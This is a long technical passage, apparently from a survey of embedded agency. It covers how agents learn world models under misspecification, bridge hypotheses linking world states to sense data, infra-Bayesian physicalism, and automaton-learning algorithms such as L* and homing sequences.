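where the sum runs over all possible observations. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives an informal argument for why this measure appears. Each observation multiplies the odds between two models by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it. Over a long stream, the logarithm of the odds grows in proportion to the difference between the models' divergences, so even a slightly closer model wins in the end. In the corridor, p = 1/4 gains only about 7% on p = 1/3 with each crossing, but after 100 crossings this amounts to odds of about 700 to 1.

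The simplest version of the theorem assumes independent observations from one fixed distribution. It also assumes that the agent's prior gives some weight to every neighbourhood of the closest model. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extends the result to models with infinitely many parameters. How fast the beliefs concentrate depends on how much prior weight lies near the closest models and on an entropy condition, which limits how rich the class is.

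If several models are equally close to the true world, the agent may never settle on one. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only two models, heads with probability 1/4 and heads with probability 3/4, and starts with even odds between them. Each head triples the odds in favour of the second model, and each tail divides them by three. When heads are five ahead, the agent favours the second model by 243 to 1. Later, tails will be five ahead and it will favour the first just as strongly, and it will keep switching between them forever. Berk's paper includes an example in which beliefs never converge within the set of closest models. *Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk 1970) gives conditions under which they do converge to a single model.

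The theorem also needs a change if the agent's actions affect its data, because *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) states it only for data that the agent doesn't influence. Suppose the corridor agent stops crossing and steps back and forth between the left end and the next cell. Every move works, so the likelihood after *k* moves is (1−p)^k, and the agent concludes that it never slips. The closest model is now p = 0, although the corridor and the class haven't changed.

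If the mix of actions is fixed, Berk's result still applies directly. If it isn't fixed, the agent's beliefs concentrate on models that come close to the best fit for the mix of actions it has taken so far, as Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019) show in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*. The mix can keep changing, because the agent's beliefs affect what it does next.

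When the true world is not in the class, an agent's predictions suffer less than the rest of its interpretation. If the agent gives a hypothesis a prior weight *w*, it gives any stream at least *w* times the probability that the hypothesis does. Its total logarithmic loss, the usual penalty for poor forecasts, therefore exceeds that of the hypothesis by at most log(1/w), however long the stream. For w = 1/1,000, this is about ten bits. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of their own environment, uses this bound to argue that AIXI need not assume the world is computable, because it will predict almost as well as any computable predictor either way.

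The survey also notes that the bound does not rule out bad calibration, wrong estimates of averages and latent variables, or mistakes about what causes what. The slip rate is one such latent variable. As for actions, the existing proofs that AIXI acts well all assume that the true world is in its class.

### Why a bounded agent leaves out its own world

Soares shows that even a class containing every program up to some generous limit always leaves out the world that contains the agent. Suppose the agent considers all programs shorter than *l* bits that run for at most *t* steps between one observation and the next. To make a prediction, it has to run all of them, which takes more than *t* steps. A program for any world that contains the agent has to carry out those steps too, so it exceeds the limit and isn't in the class, and the agent gives probability zero to its own existence.

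Raising the limit doesn't help, because the agent's own computation grows with it. With a thousand programs and a limit of a million steps each, the agent needs up to a billion steps per turn. If its designers raise the limit to a billion, the agent needs up to a trillion. Some faster program might happen to produce the same stream, but that program would not describe a world with this agent in it.

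Worlds that contain other learners cause a related difficulty, the *grain of truth problem*. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that learns to do well against everything in the class may not belong to the class. If both players use such strategies, each faces an opponent they had ruled out.

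*Reflective oracles* are one proposed solution to the grain of truth problem. They answer questions about programs that can consult the same oracle, and they avoid paradoxes by sometimes answering at random. Agents that use them can model each other. *Embedded Agency* calls this a very general solution, but notes that the agents need unlimited computing power. Kosoy and Pathak consider the problem still open. On the podcast AXRP, Vanessa Kosoy objects that the agents must agree beforehand on which oracle to use.

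Soares's argument also assumes that considering a world means computing what happens in it. According to *Embedded Agency*, a small agent might know the exact laws and starting state of its universe but only be able to work out the consequences roughly. It would then be uncertain about the results of calculations as well as about the facts. *Logical induction* is an early attempt at a theory of uncertainty about calculations.

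### Infra-Bayesianism: hypotheses that leave things open

*Infra-Bayesianism*, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, lets an agent describe some features of the world and leave the rest unspecified. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis assigns a probability to every possible observation. In the basic version of infra-Bayesianism, each hypothesis is instead a *credal set*, a closed set of probability distributions that contains every mixture of its members.

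On AXRP, Kosoy gives the example of a world that produces an endless sequence of bits. One hypothesis might be that every even-numbered bit is zero. Its credal set contains all the distributions in which this is certain, whatever they imply about the odd-numbered bits. Averaging these distributions would work less well, because the average gives definite predictions about the odd bits. If those bits come from a process too complex for the agent to compute, the predictions may be badly wrong.

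The corridor agent could use the hypothesis "if I keep moving right from the left end, I will reach the right end within six moves". This is true of the five-cell corridor, even if the agent has no five-cell model. The hypothesis doesn't determine how many cells there are or whether moves ever slip.

To choose an action, the agent works out the lowest expected reward that any distribution in the set allows, and picks the action for which this worst case is best. If it has several hypotheses, it can average their worst cases using its prior. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, measure how well an agent learns by its *regret* over *T* rounds:

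regret = T · maxₐ min_{P ∈ M(a)} E_P[r] − expected total reward

Here *M(a)* is the set of distributions that a true hypothesis *M* allows after action *a*, and *r* is the reward. The distribution may change within this set each round, even in response to the agent's past behaviour. An agent with low regret earns at least roughly what the true hypothesis guarantees. If several hypotheses are true, this holds for the one with the highest guarantee.

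The class therefore only has to contain some true partial description of the world, not the true world itself. If every hypothesis in the class is false, the guarantee disappears. The guarantee is also weaker than the usual one, because it compares the agent with a worst case instead of the best it could have done in the real world.

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) measured how much reward this pessimism loses, using what they call the first proof-of-concept implementation. An agent repeatedly chooses between two levers. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, the other with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the better lever also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The Bayesian agent starts with a probability that its world is risky, whereas the infra-Bayesian agent assumes the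 worse of the two cases. Regret here means the loss compared with an agent that knows the true world.

| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

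When most worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian agent with a bad prior, but no better than one with a good prior. When most worlds were safe, its median regret was about a hundred times higher. An agent would reach a regret of 39.6 by pulling the worse lever 99 times and losing 0.4 each time.

The experiment provides little evidence about classes that exclude the true world, because the badly informed Bayesian agent still gave risky worlds a probability of 1%. A single catastrophe would have taught it that its world was risky, but too late to avoid that catastrophe. The problems were also very small, and the worlds had no hidden states that change over time, so neither agent had to work out which state it was in.

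Updating is also more complicated. An infra-Bayesian agent may choose a plan that hedges between two possible observations. If it then applies Bayes' rule to every distribution in its set, it ignores the observation that didn't occur. A different plan may now have the best worst case, and the agent would then abandon its original plan halfway through. To prevent this, Kosoy and Appel attach to each distribution the probability of the actual observations under it and the reward expected in the branches that did not happen.

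Computation is another difficulty. Appel and Kosoy prove regret bounds but do not address computational efficiency. Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient algorithm for a special case in which each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the agent's action to the average outcome. Its regret over T rounds grows roughly as √T, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. But several small generalisations of this case are NP-hard, so no fast algorithm exists for them unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false.

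Their learner may also never fully learn the true hypothesis. If some of what the equations allow never happens, the agent can't tell the true equations from stricter ones that rule it out. This doesn't matter for its reward, which it calculates from its actions and observations. It would matter for an agent that wanted diamonds, since a constraint on observations may not involve diamonds. A later extension, infra-Bayesian physicalism, adds hypotheses about the physical world behind the observations.

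## Linking world states to sense data

A description of a world doesn't predict an agent's observations unless something connects it to the agent's senses. Suppose two robots share a four-cell corridor, and a complete record gives both positions at every moment. One robot is in cell 2 and reads "neither", while the other is in cell 4 and reads "right end". The record is the same for both, so neither robot can work out its own reading from the record alone. It also needs to know which robot it is and which reading each cell produces.

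These two facts take only a few words to state for a corridor, but far more for physics. Kosoy explained why to Filan (2022) in episode 14 of AXRP. Physicists state their laws in terms of things like quantum fields, and those laws don't specify what a person will see after turning their head by two degrees. The translation from fields to images is much more complicated than a short, elegant equation. An agent that prefers simple explanations therefore has to accept a very complicated one, because it needs both the laws and the translation.

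### Bridge hypotheses

In *Bridge Collapse*, Bensinger (2014) calls a bridge rule a *bridge hypothesis* when the agent treats it as an uncertain belief. His example is an agent called Cai, which receives four colours at a time, each cyan, magenta or yellow. Cai believes it is the middle tile of a three-by-three grid, in which every tile is black, white or grey and changes according to fixed laws. It also believes the four colours come from the tiles to its south, west, north and east.

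Suppose the northern colour changes from yellow to cyan for one moment, then back to yellow. Cai could believe that black tiles look cyan, white tiles look yellow and grey tiles look magenta, wherever they are. The northern tile must then have turned black for a moment, and to explain this Cai needs two laws of motion with an exception to each. Or Cai could believe that grey tiles look cyan when they are to the north. It then needs only one law, that neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades. The first hypothesis has a simpler bridge than the second but more complex physics. Both fit everything Cai has seen so far, but they predict different observations later.

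Bridge hypotheses are awkward, but an agent needs them because its data and its hypotheses are different kinds of thing, which Bensinger thinks designers should keep apart. Cai's data are colours and its hypotheses are about tiles. It needs the hypotheses to form expectations, the colours to update its beliefs, and bridge hypotheses to connect the two. Without that connection, it would collect colours but be unable to use them.

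Designers could instead give the agent a fixed bridge rule, as Yudkowsky did for AIXI-atomic. They would then have to be certain how the agent's readings arise from physics, and the rule would fail as soon as someone replaced the agent's camera.

A commenter on Bensinger's article replies that a capable learner will find whatever model of itself it needs. AIXI is a good test of this claim. Its only fixed rule is that a program's output is the next reading. Some of its programs simulate physics and then pick out the voltages in one camera cable, so they contain their own bridge from world states to sense data. AIXI learns this bridge together with the physics by discarding the programs that pick out the wrong cable.

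This works for the senses, but Bensinger is also concerned with the agent's own thinking. AIXI's programs can affect AIXI only by sending it readings, so none of them can represent a pill that erases AIXI's memories or edits its source code, which people can easily imagine. The commenter agrees that AIXI cannot model changes to itself, because AIXI isn't computable but its programs are. But he thinks computable versions could easily represent themselves as part of the environment. Soares's argument about bounded agents suggests this would not be easy, at least for an agent that runs every program up to some limit.

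### The agent's own death

Bensinger calls agents like AIXI *Cartesian*, after Descartes, because they treat the mind as separate from the physical world. If an anvil is about to fall on the computer that runs such an agent, the agent may expect its readings to continue after the computer is crushed. The commenter answers that the agent can still represent its destruction as an event after which it can never earn reward again.

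AIXI could predict this without having died before. If the camera-cable program goes on simulating physics after the anvil lands, the cable carries no voltage, so the program predicts blank readings. But AIXI has tested the program only while the cable was intact. One version of the program might follow the metal of the cable wherever the pieces go, while another might read whatever occupies the place where the cable used to be. Both fit the stream so far, but they may disagree once the cable is in pieces. AIXI can compare them only by their lengths, because it would have to destroy the cable to get evidence that distinguishes them.

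We could also represent death as the end of the stream. Some of AIXI's programs stop printing, and we can interpret their share of the weight as AIXI's estimate of the probability that it is about to die. AIXI counts no reward after death, which is the same as counting a reward of zero. Death is therefore the worst outcome if rewards run from 0 to 1, but it becomes the best if we subtract 1 from every reward so that they run from −1 to 0, even though this doesn't change how lives of equal length are ranked. Each time AIXI survives another step, it discards the programs that would have stopped there, so its estimated chance of survival tends to rise.

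*The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue about repairing AIXI, considers trainers who try to teach it to avoid fatal accidents by threatening to punish it for falling off cliffs. The punishment might have to be about as large as all the reward AIXI could ever earn. But an AIXI that falls off a cliff will not be around to receive the punishment, so the trainers would be relying on their ability to mislead an extremely good predictor.

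Bensinger's alternative is an agent whose hypotheses include its own hardware. Suppose Cai wants as many grey tiles as possible and has learned that its sensor is on its left side, its motor is on its right, and its actions depend on what the sensor detects. It can predict that if something smashes the sensor, its actions will fit the environment less well and there will be fewer grey tiles. So it protects the sensor, although nobody programmed it to. It can predict the same result from a damaged memory or an altered goal. If it sees an anvil crush another machine made of the same kind of tiles, it also has evidence about itself.

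Bensinger says that this is still highly informal. Some of the difficulty is also unrelated to bridges. The commenter points out that no agent can learn by trial and error which mistakes are fatal, so it needs either prior knowledge that suits its environment or a supervisor.

### Why bridges must have a price

If an agent can choose any bridge, it can make almost any world fit its stream. Suppose an agent that only watches has received the results of *N* fair coin tosses, one bit at a time. Take a world that contains only a clock, which ticks through the states 1, 2, 3 and so on without repeating. This world fits the stream perfectly if the bridge is a lookup table in which state 1 produces the first bit the agent received, state 2 produces the second, and so on to state *N*.

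The same trick works for any stream of *N* bits and any world that passes through at least *N* different states, such as a cooling rock. So if every mapping is allowed, to claim that a certain world lies behind the agent's readings is to claim only that it has enough states.

Philosophers discuss the same problem for language and computation. If the words of a theory may refer to whatever makes the theory true, we learn little more from the theory than how many things exist. And if an object runs a program whenever someone can map the object's states onto the program's, a rock runs every program. A common reply is that the mapping must also give the right results for inputs that never occurred. A lookup table can still meet this requirement if the world also keeps a record of the agent's actions, but the table must be much larger. With two possible actions and 20 time steps, it needs about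 2.1 million entries, one for each possible action sequence, instead of the 20 needed for the bits the agent actually received.

The size of the table suggests a remedy, which is to count the bridge as part of the explanation. The agent gives each interpretation the weight

2^−(length of the world + length of the bridge)

where both lengths are in bits, as in Solomonoff induction. A table for *N* random bits takes about *N* bits to write down, because no shorter description of random bits usually exists. The clock and its table therefore cost about as much as simply listing the stream.

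The table also doesn't help the agent predict the next bit. Of the tables that cover one more bit, two agree with everything seen so far, one with 0 as the next bit and the other with 1. They are equally long, so the agent gives each outcome a probability of one half, as it could have done without a clock.

Now suppose the stream is not random and a short theory predicts it exactly. The theory takes 300 bits for its physics and 200 bits for its bridge, and the clock takes 50 bits.

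| Readings so far | Clock and table, in bits | Physics and bridge, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 150 | 500 |
| 450 | 500 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1,050 | 500 |

After 1,000 readings, the theory has 2^550 times the weight of the clock and table. If the bits needed to specify bridges were not counted, the clock would need 50 bits and the theory 300, so the clock would have 2^250 times the theory's weight however long the agent watched. The agent would keep assigning each new bit a probability of one half, although the stream follows a simple law.

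Noise delays the change but doesn't prevent it. If the theory gives each reading it predicts a probability of 0.9 and is right nine times out of ten, correcting its errors takes about 0.47 bits per reading, while the table still takes 1. The theory becomes the shorter encoding after about 850 readings instead of 450.

The more complicated the bridge, the more readings the exact theory needs to catch up. If the bridge took 10,000 bits instead of 200, the theory would need 10,250 readings. Kosoy's complaint about the translation from quantum fields to camera images is partly that it adds so many bits to the true explanation.

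One arbitrary choice in the formula is that it gives a bit of physics the same weight as a bit of bridge. No fact about the world shows the agent that equal weighting is right. Suppose Cai's first hypothesis takes 60 bits for the laws and 10 for the bridge, and its second takes 45 and 25. The totals are equal, so Cai considers the two equally likely. If each bit of bridge counted twice, the totals would be 80 and 95, and Cai would consider the first hypothesis about 33,000 times as likely as the second.

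The lengths also depend on the programming language. A language with a short word for "seen to the north" would favour Cai's second hypothesis. Translating from one general-purpose language to another adds at most a fixed number of bits, so when two interpretations predict different readings, enough evidence can outweigh the choice of language. If they have the same interface, no evidence can outweigh it, and the language alone determines which one the agent prefers.

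### What an agent can learn about its sensors

An agent doesn't have to guess all of the link between world states and its sense data, because its sensor readings contain information about how the sensors are arranged. Roboticists call sensors *uninterpreted* if nobody has told the robot what they measure or where they are.

Suppose a robot has four light sensors, A, B, C and D, in a row facing a wall. Their order from left to right is B, D, A, C, but someone has mixed up the wires, so the robot doesn't know this. The wall's brightness changes by a random amount from each sensor's position to the next. These changes are independent, with an average of 0 and an average squared size of 1. The average squared difference between two sensors' readings therefore equals the number of steps between them, so neighbouring sensors tend to give similar readings.

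The robot looks at many different stretches of wall and works out this average for every pair:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

B and C differ most, so they must be at the two ends. D is one step from B, and A is two steps from B, which gives the order B, D, A, C. If the random changes follow a bell curve, 200 independent views of the wall are enough to estimate each average with a typical error of about 10%. For sensors on a surface, the robot can look for points in the plane whose distances from each other match the differences as closely as possible. Statisticians call this *multidimensional scaling*.

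The reverse order, C, A, D, B, fits the table equally well, so the method can't distinguish left from right, just as the stream couldn't show whether the corridor was a mirror image with crossed wires. The method also assumes that nearby places look alike. If every spot on the wall had a random brightness unrelated to its neighbours, the readings from every pair of sensors would differ by the same amount on average, and the table would contain no information about the layout.

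Once the robot has the order, it can find out what its motors do. It tries a command and checks which shift of the old readings best matches the new ones. If D now reads what A read before, and A reads what C read before, the command moved the robot one step towards C. A command that shifts the readings the other way is its opposite, so the robot can learn which commands undo each other without knowing anything about wheels.

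A similar comparison can reveal how many dimensions space has. If a lamp moves one metre to the left, the robot can restore its old readings by moving one metre to the left too, but it can't restore them by moving if the lamp changes colour. So the changes that both the robot and the world can produce are changes in relative position.

To count them, the robot makes many small movements while the world stands still, records how its readings change, and counts the independent directions of change. Call this number *p*. It then stands still while the world changes and counts again, which gives *e*. Finally it counts the directions when both change together, which gives *b*. Changes that both can produce appear in *p* and in *e*, but only once in *b*. Their number is therefore

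d = p + e − b

For example, suppose the robot can slide in two directions on a flat floor and can widen its pupil, so *p* = 3. The lamp can slide in the same two directions and change colour, so *e* = 3. The readings depend on four numbers (two for the lamp's position relative to the robot, one for the pupil's width and one for the lamp's colour), so *b* = 4. The formula gives 3 + 3 − 4 = 2, which is the dimension of the floor. The robot needs enough sensors to register all four kinds of change, but it doesn't need to know where they are or what they measure.

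If the robot and the lamp could also turn, and the readings depended on which way they faced, the same method would give 3 for a flat floor, because it counts turning as a way of moving. In three-dimensional space it would give 6.

The method can go wrong if something other than movement cancels a change in the world. Suppose the lamp changes in brightness instead of colour. The robot can then compensate for a dimmer lamp by widening its pupil, so the lamp and pupil together account for only one direction of change, and *b* falls to 3. The formula then gives 3, and brightness looks like a third dimension of space.

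### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

An agent that has learned its sensor layout still describes the world from its own point of view. In her conversation with Filan, Kosoy illustrates the problem with an agent whose camera is covered by a towel, turning every pixel black. The agent has to take seriously the hypothesis that the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, has a different value whenever all its pixels are black. A physicist would dismiss this hypothesis because covering a camera cannot change the laws of nature.

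The trouble comes from how the agent measures simplicity. Its hypotheses already contain its pixels, so the condition "all pixels black" might add only 20 bits, which gives the strange hypothesis about a millionth of the weight of ordinary physics. If the agent had to pick out this camera among all the particles in the universe, the condition might take 1,000 bits, and the hypothesis would have almost no weight. A Cartesian agent also takes its own existence for granted, so it can't favour the theory of evolution for explaining how beings like itself arose.

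Kosoy and Appel developed *infra-Bayesian physicalism* to avoid these problems. Their agent describes the whole universe without giving itself a special place, then searches that universe for its own source code. If the code is running somewhere and receiving certain inputs, the agent expects to see those inputs. It can more or less ignore any universe where its code isn't running.

The agent therefore needs a way to tell which programs a universe runs. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Ogren, 2025) begins its formal account with two sets. The set Γ contains the *computational universes*, each of which gives an answer to every calculation under consideration, including what the agent's own program would do after any stream. Only one of them has every answer right. The set Φ contains the possible physical universes. A hypothesis is a joint infra-Bayesian belief about both, which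 can leave some probabilities unspecified.

For example, suppose a robot is in the middle of a corridor and its program must choose left or right. Γ has two members, L and R, for the two possible choices. Φ also has two, for the robot's body ending up at the left end or the right end. Under the hypothesis "wired", the body goes wherever the program chooses. Under the hypothesis "unplugged", the body ends up at the left end whatever the program would have chosen. Neither hypothesis gives a probability for L or R.

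The *bridge transform* takes such a hypothesis and determines which calculations the physical universe carries out. It extends each combination of an answer and a physical universe with a set α, which contains all the answers compatible with what physically happened. If α contains only one answer, physical events have settled the question and the program is running. If α contains both L and R, nothing in the physical universe depends on the answer. In Ogren's example, if the physical universe were compatible with two different answers to 7 × 9, nobody could ever have worked out the product on a calculator or arranged 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid.

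A proposed α has to pass two tests. First, the true answer must always belong to α. Second, replacing the true answer with any other member of α must not produce something that the hypothesis rules out. More precisely, let *s* be any function that maps answers to answers. If we apply *s* to the true answer, delete the cases where the new answer is not in α, and leave the physical universe unchanged, the resulting probabilities over answers and physical universes must still belong to the hypothesis.

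Suppose the answer is L and the body is at the left end. Under "wired", α cannot contain both answers, because replacing L with R would leave the body at the left end although the program chose right, which the hypothesis rules out. So α can contain only L, and the program is running. Under "unplugged", the hypothesis allows the same replacement, so α can contain both answers.

An unreliable motor is an intermediate case. Suppose the body ends up at the left end with probability 0.9 if the program chooses left and 0.3 if it chooses right. The two predictions overlap by 0.3 for the left end and 0.1 for the right end, or 0.4 in total, so the transform allows a probability of at most 0.4 that the program isn't running.

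The hypothesis also has to leave the probabilities of L and R open, because with ordinary probabilities nearly every program would count as running in every universe. Suppose the hypothesis gave each answer a probability of one half in the "unplugged" case. If α always contained both answers, we could replace every L with R, which would give R a probability of one. The hypothesis rules that out, so the replacement would fail, and the program would count as running even though nothing depends on it.

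The transform also limits the claim that a rock runs the agent's program. Being able to map the rock's states onto the program's is not enough. The hypothesis would also have to include the claim that the rock would be in a different state if the program gave a different answer. An agent could entertain such a hypothesis, but every bit of the description that connects the rock to the program would count against it.

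The agent's goal is a *loss*, a number it tries to keep low. The loss depends on the answers in Γ and on the set α, but not directly on Φ. One hypothesis may describe the universe as atoms and another as quantum fields, with completely different sets of physical states. The bridge transform turns both into beliefs about the same calculations, so the same loss applies to both.

To give an agent a goal about diamonds, its designers would choose a theory of physics that clearly defines diamonds and write a program that simulates it. A history containing diamonds would count as real if the universe carries out the calculations that produce that history. The agent could later adopt a different theory of physics and keep its goal, if the universe, as the new theory describes it, still carries out these calculations. But the designers have to choose the original theory, and nobody has settled how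 the method should work if that theory involves chance.

### The monotonicity objection

The original bridge transform can show that a calculation is running but can never rule it out. Under "unplugged", α may contain both answers, but the tests also allow an α that contains only L. Replacing L with R then leads to a case that we delete, so it can't produce a forbidden combination. Kosoy and Appel allowed this because a closer look at the physical universe might always reveal some detail that depends on the calculation.

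The transform has strange consequences for the agent's goals. Suppose a computer simulates a person in pain, and the agent's loss is 10 if the simulation runs and 0 if it doesn't. An infra-Bayesian agent judges an action by its worst case, and the transform allows the simulation to be running somewhere even if the agent unplugs the computer. The worst-case loss is 10 either way, so the agent has no reason to unplug the computer.

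In effect, such an agent can only have goals for which running more calculations is never worse, which is called the *monotonicity principle*. An empty universe is then the worst possible outcome. For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, death is the worst outcome, and an extra copy of itself can never do harm, however miserable the copy is. Many people would disagree, since they can imagine lives and worlds worse than nothing.

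Ogren removes the principle by changing the transform to a *conservative* bridge transform. This starts from the proposals in which α is as large as the tests allow, so that no more calculations run than necessary. It then adds whatever else it needs to pass the tests, along with mixtures of the results. Under "unplugged", the new transform implies that the program isn't running. Once the plug is out and nothing physical depends on the simulated person, the loss is 0, so the agent has a reason to pull the plug.

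The change has a drawback, which Ogren gives in a footnote. Making a hypothesis more specific should only rule out possibilities, but under the conservative transform it sometimes adds them. Under "unplugged", the program certainly isn't running. Now suppose the agent adds the fact that the program would choose left. R is no longer a permitted answer, so α can contain only L, and the transform implies that the program is running, even though nothing about the physical universe has changed. The original transform avoids this problem because it allowed for a running program all along. Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar repair and expected that adding possibilities in this way would interfere with learning.

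Ogren credits Kosoy with all of the mathematics, so his reply is not an independent defence of the theory. He argues that the theory probably captures something important, because it was designed to solve one problem and also addresses several others, such as how an agent can care about things it doesn't observe. But he considers the lack of a theory of learning its biggest remaining gap. As of April 2025, nobody had defined a suitable measure of regret for these agents or proved a bound on it. So although the theory replaces a long bridge rule with a search for the agent's own code, it doesn't yet specify how much data the agent would need to find that code.

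## Searching for an explicit world that explains the stream

A prior over worlds and bridges determines which interpretation an agent should prefer, but the agent still has to find it. AIXI finds its interpretation by running every program, which no real computer can do. A practical agent has to search a smaller class or search a large one selectively. The algorithms in this section look for an explicit world, with states and rules that a person could read. Neural networks that learn hidden states as long lists of numbers are a separate approach.

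### Learning a finite automaton by experiment

Suppose the agent knows only that its world is a *finite automaton*. The world has a finite number of states, each state always gives the same reading, and each action always leads from a given state to the same next state. The four-cell corridor is an example. L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin introduced in 1987, can find such a world by experiment, but the agent must be able to restart the world in the same state at any time. It also needs a teacher who checks each model it proposes and, if the model is wrong, gives a sequence of actions for which the model predicts the wrong reading.

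The agent keeps a table with a row for each action sequence it has tried after a restart and a column for each follow-up experiment. Suppose a restart puts the agent in cell 1 of the corridor. L and R stand for moves left and right.

At first, the only column is the current reading. The agent reads "left end" at the start and after L, but "neither" after R, so there must be at least two states. After RR it reads "neither" again, and after RL it reads "left end". Two states can explain all this, so the agent proposes a two-state world in which moving right always gives "neither". The teacher answers with RRR, which gives "right end".

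The agent adds RR and RRR to its rows. R and RR still look alike, but one more move right gives "neither" after R and "right end" after RR. So the agent adds that move as a second column, and the table now has four different rows:

| Actions since the restart | Reading now | Reading after one more move right |
|---|---|---|
| None | left end | neither |
| R | neither | neither |
| RR | neither | right end |
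| RRR | right end | right end |

To find out where each move leads, the agent extends each row by one action and looks for a row that matches the result. For example, after RRL it reads "neither", and after one more move right it reads "neither" again. This matches the row for R, so moving left from the third state leads to the second. When the agent has done this for every row and both moves, it has recovered the four-cell corridor.

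L* never adds an unnecessary state, because two rows differ only if some experiment distinguishes them. Each correction from the teacher reveals at least one new state, so a world with *n* states takes at most *n* − 1 corrections. The result is the smallest automaton that produces the right readings. In the red and blue corridor from earlier, L* would also find four states.

The teacher is unrealistic, but an agent can test its model on random sequences of moves instead. If the model gave the wrong reading at least 1% of the time, its chance of passing 500 tests would be at most 0.99^500, which is less than 1%. But an agent can pass many such tests and still be wrong about something important. Suppose the corridor has a door that opens only after one particular sequence of 20 moves. A random sequence of 20 moves opens it about once in a million attempts, so the agent will almost certainly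 settle on a world without a door.

### Homing sequences

An agent with a single stream can't restart its world. Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire adapted L* to this case with *homing sequences*. A homing sequence is a fixed series of actions that lets the agent work out from its readings which state it has ended up in, whatever state it started from.

In the corridor, two moves right make a homing sequence, if the agent reads its sensor after each move:

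| Starting cell | Readings | Final cell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | neither, neither | 3 |
| 2 | neither, right end | 4 |
| 3 | right end, right end | 4 |
| 4 | right end, right end | 4 |

If the agent reads "neither" twice, it is in cell 3; otherwise it is in cell 4. It may not learn where it started, since cells 3 and 4 give the same readings, but it doesn't need to.

Three moves right would always take the agent to cell 4, so it wouldn't need to look at the readings. Not every world has a sequence like that. If the four cells form a ring and only one is marked, every move shifts all the possible positions by one, so two different positions never become the same. Three moves right are still a homing sequence, because the agent can tell where it ended up from when it passed the mark, or from not passing it.

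Once the agent has a homing sequence, it can use each possible result as a restart. It runs the sequence, notes the readings, does an experiment and records the outcome in the table for those readings. In the corridor it would keep three tables, one for each pair of readings. Two of them start from cell 4, which wastes some effort but does no harm.

The agent can't work out a homing sequence without knowing its world, but it can guess one and lengthen it when the guess fails. Suppose it guesses that a single move right is enough. After the reading "neither", it could be in cell 2 or cell 3. If it moves right again, it sometimes reads "neither" and sometimes "right end". In a deterministic world, the same experiment from the same state always gives the same reading, so the first "neither" must correspond to at least two states. The agent adds the second move to its guess, which gives the sequence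 in the table above.

The agent extends its guess at most *n* − 1 times, because each extension splits one of the old results into at least two, and *n* starting states can't give more than *n* different results.

The method assumes that the agent can return to every state, since it can't repeat experiments in a room if the door locks behind it. It also assumes that there is no noise. If moves sometimes slipped, the same experiment could give different readings from the same cell, and the agent would keep lengthening its sequence to separate states that don't exist. Rivest and Schapire's method still needs a source of counterexamples, such as a teacher or random tests.

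### When the effects of an action are hidden

The agent in the corridor never sees its cell, but it can learn the corridor because every difference between cells eventually shows up in a reading. *Learning Actions Models* (Bolander and Gierasimczuk, 2015) examines what an agent can learn about an action from its effects, first when the agent can see those effects completely and then when it can't.

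A state description lists which of a fixed set of statements are true, such as "the light is on". Each observation gives the full state before and after an action. The agent starts with every possible rule for what the action does and deletes those that an observation contradicts.

In one example, an agent has a button that may control a light. It starts with four candidate rules for what pressing the button does: a light that is off stays off, a light that is off comes on, a light that is on stays on, and a light that is on goes off. The agent presses the button while the light is off, and the light comes on, which eliminates the first rule. It presses again and the light goes off, which eliminates the third. The remaining two rules describe a switch that reverses the light. If the light had stayed on after the second press, the remaining rules would have described a button that only turns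 the light on.

Bolander and Gierasimczuk prove that an agent can learn any deterministic, fully visible action this way and correctly declare at some point that it has finished. They call this *finite identifiability*. For actions that involve chance, the agent can only achieve *identifiability in the limit*, which means it eventually settles on the right answer but never knows that it has. For example, if a coin always lands tails, no number of tosses rules out heads on a later toss, so the agent can keep the right hypothesis forever without being able to confirm it.

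Both results assume that the agent eventually sees every possible outcome of the action from every state. Twenty statements give about a million states, and the general method for deterministic actions waits until the agent has seen a result from each. The learned model may also be longer than necessary. For a binary counter with *n* digits, a simpler version of the method produces 2^n rules, although *n* + 1 are enough. For ten digits, this is 1,024 rules instead of 11.

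They conclude that an agent can't learn exactly what a partly visible action does if the action makes some statement true or false and the agent can never observe that statement. They support this with an example, not a general theorem. The corridor shows that an agent can still learn about a hidden effect if it has visible consequences later. The agent can't see whether a move takes it from cell 2 to cell 3, but it can find out by continuing to move right. It can't learn about an effect that never has visible consequences, such as a change in the corridor's undetectable colour.

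### Theories made of objects and laws

An automaton has a separate state for every possible arrangement of the world. Ten lamps, each on or off, give 1,024 states, and an agent that has learned what switch 1 does in one state has learned nothing about what it does in the other 1,023. A theory expressed in terms of lamps and switches can describe the switch's effect in all 1,024 states with a single rule.

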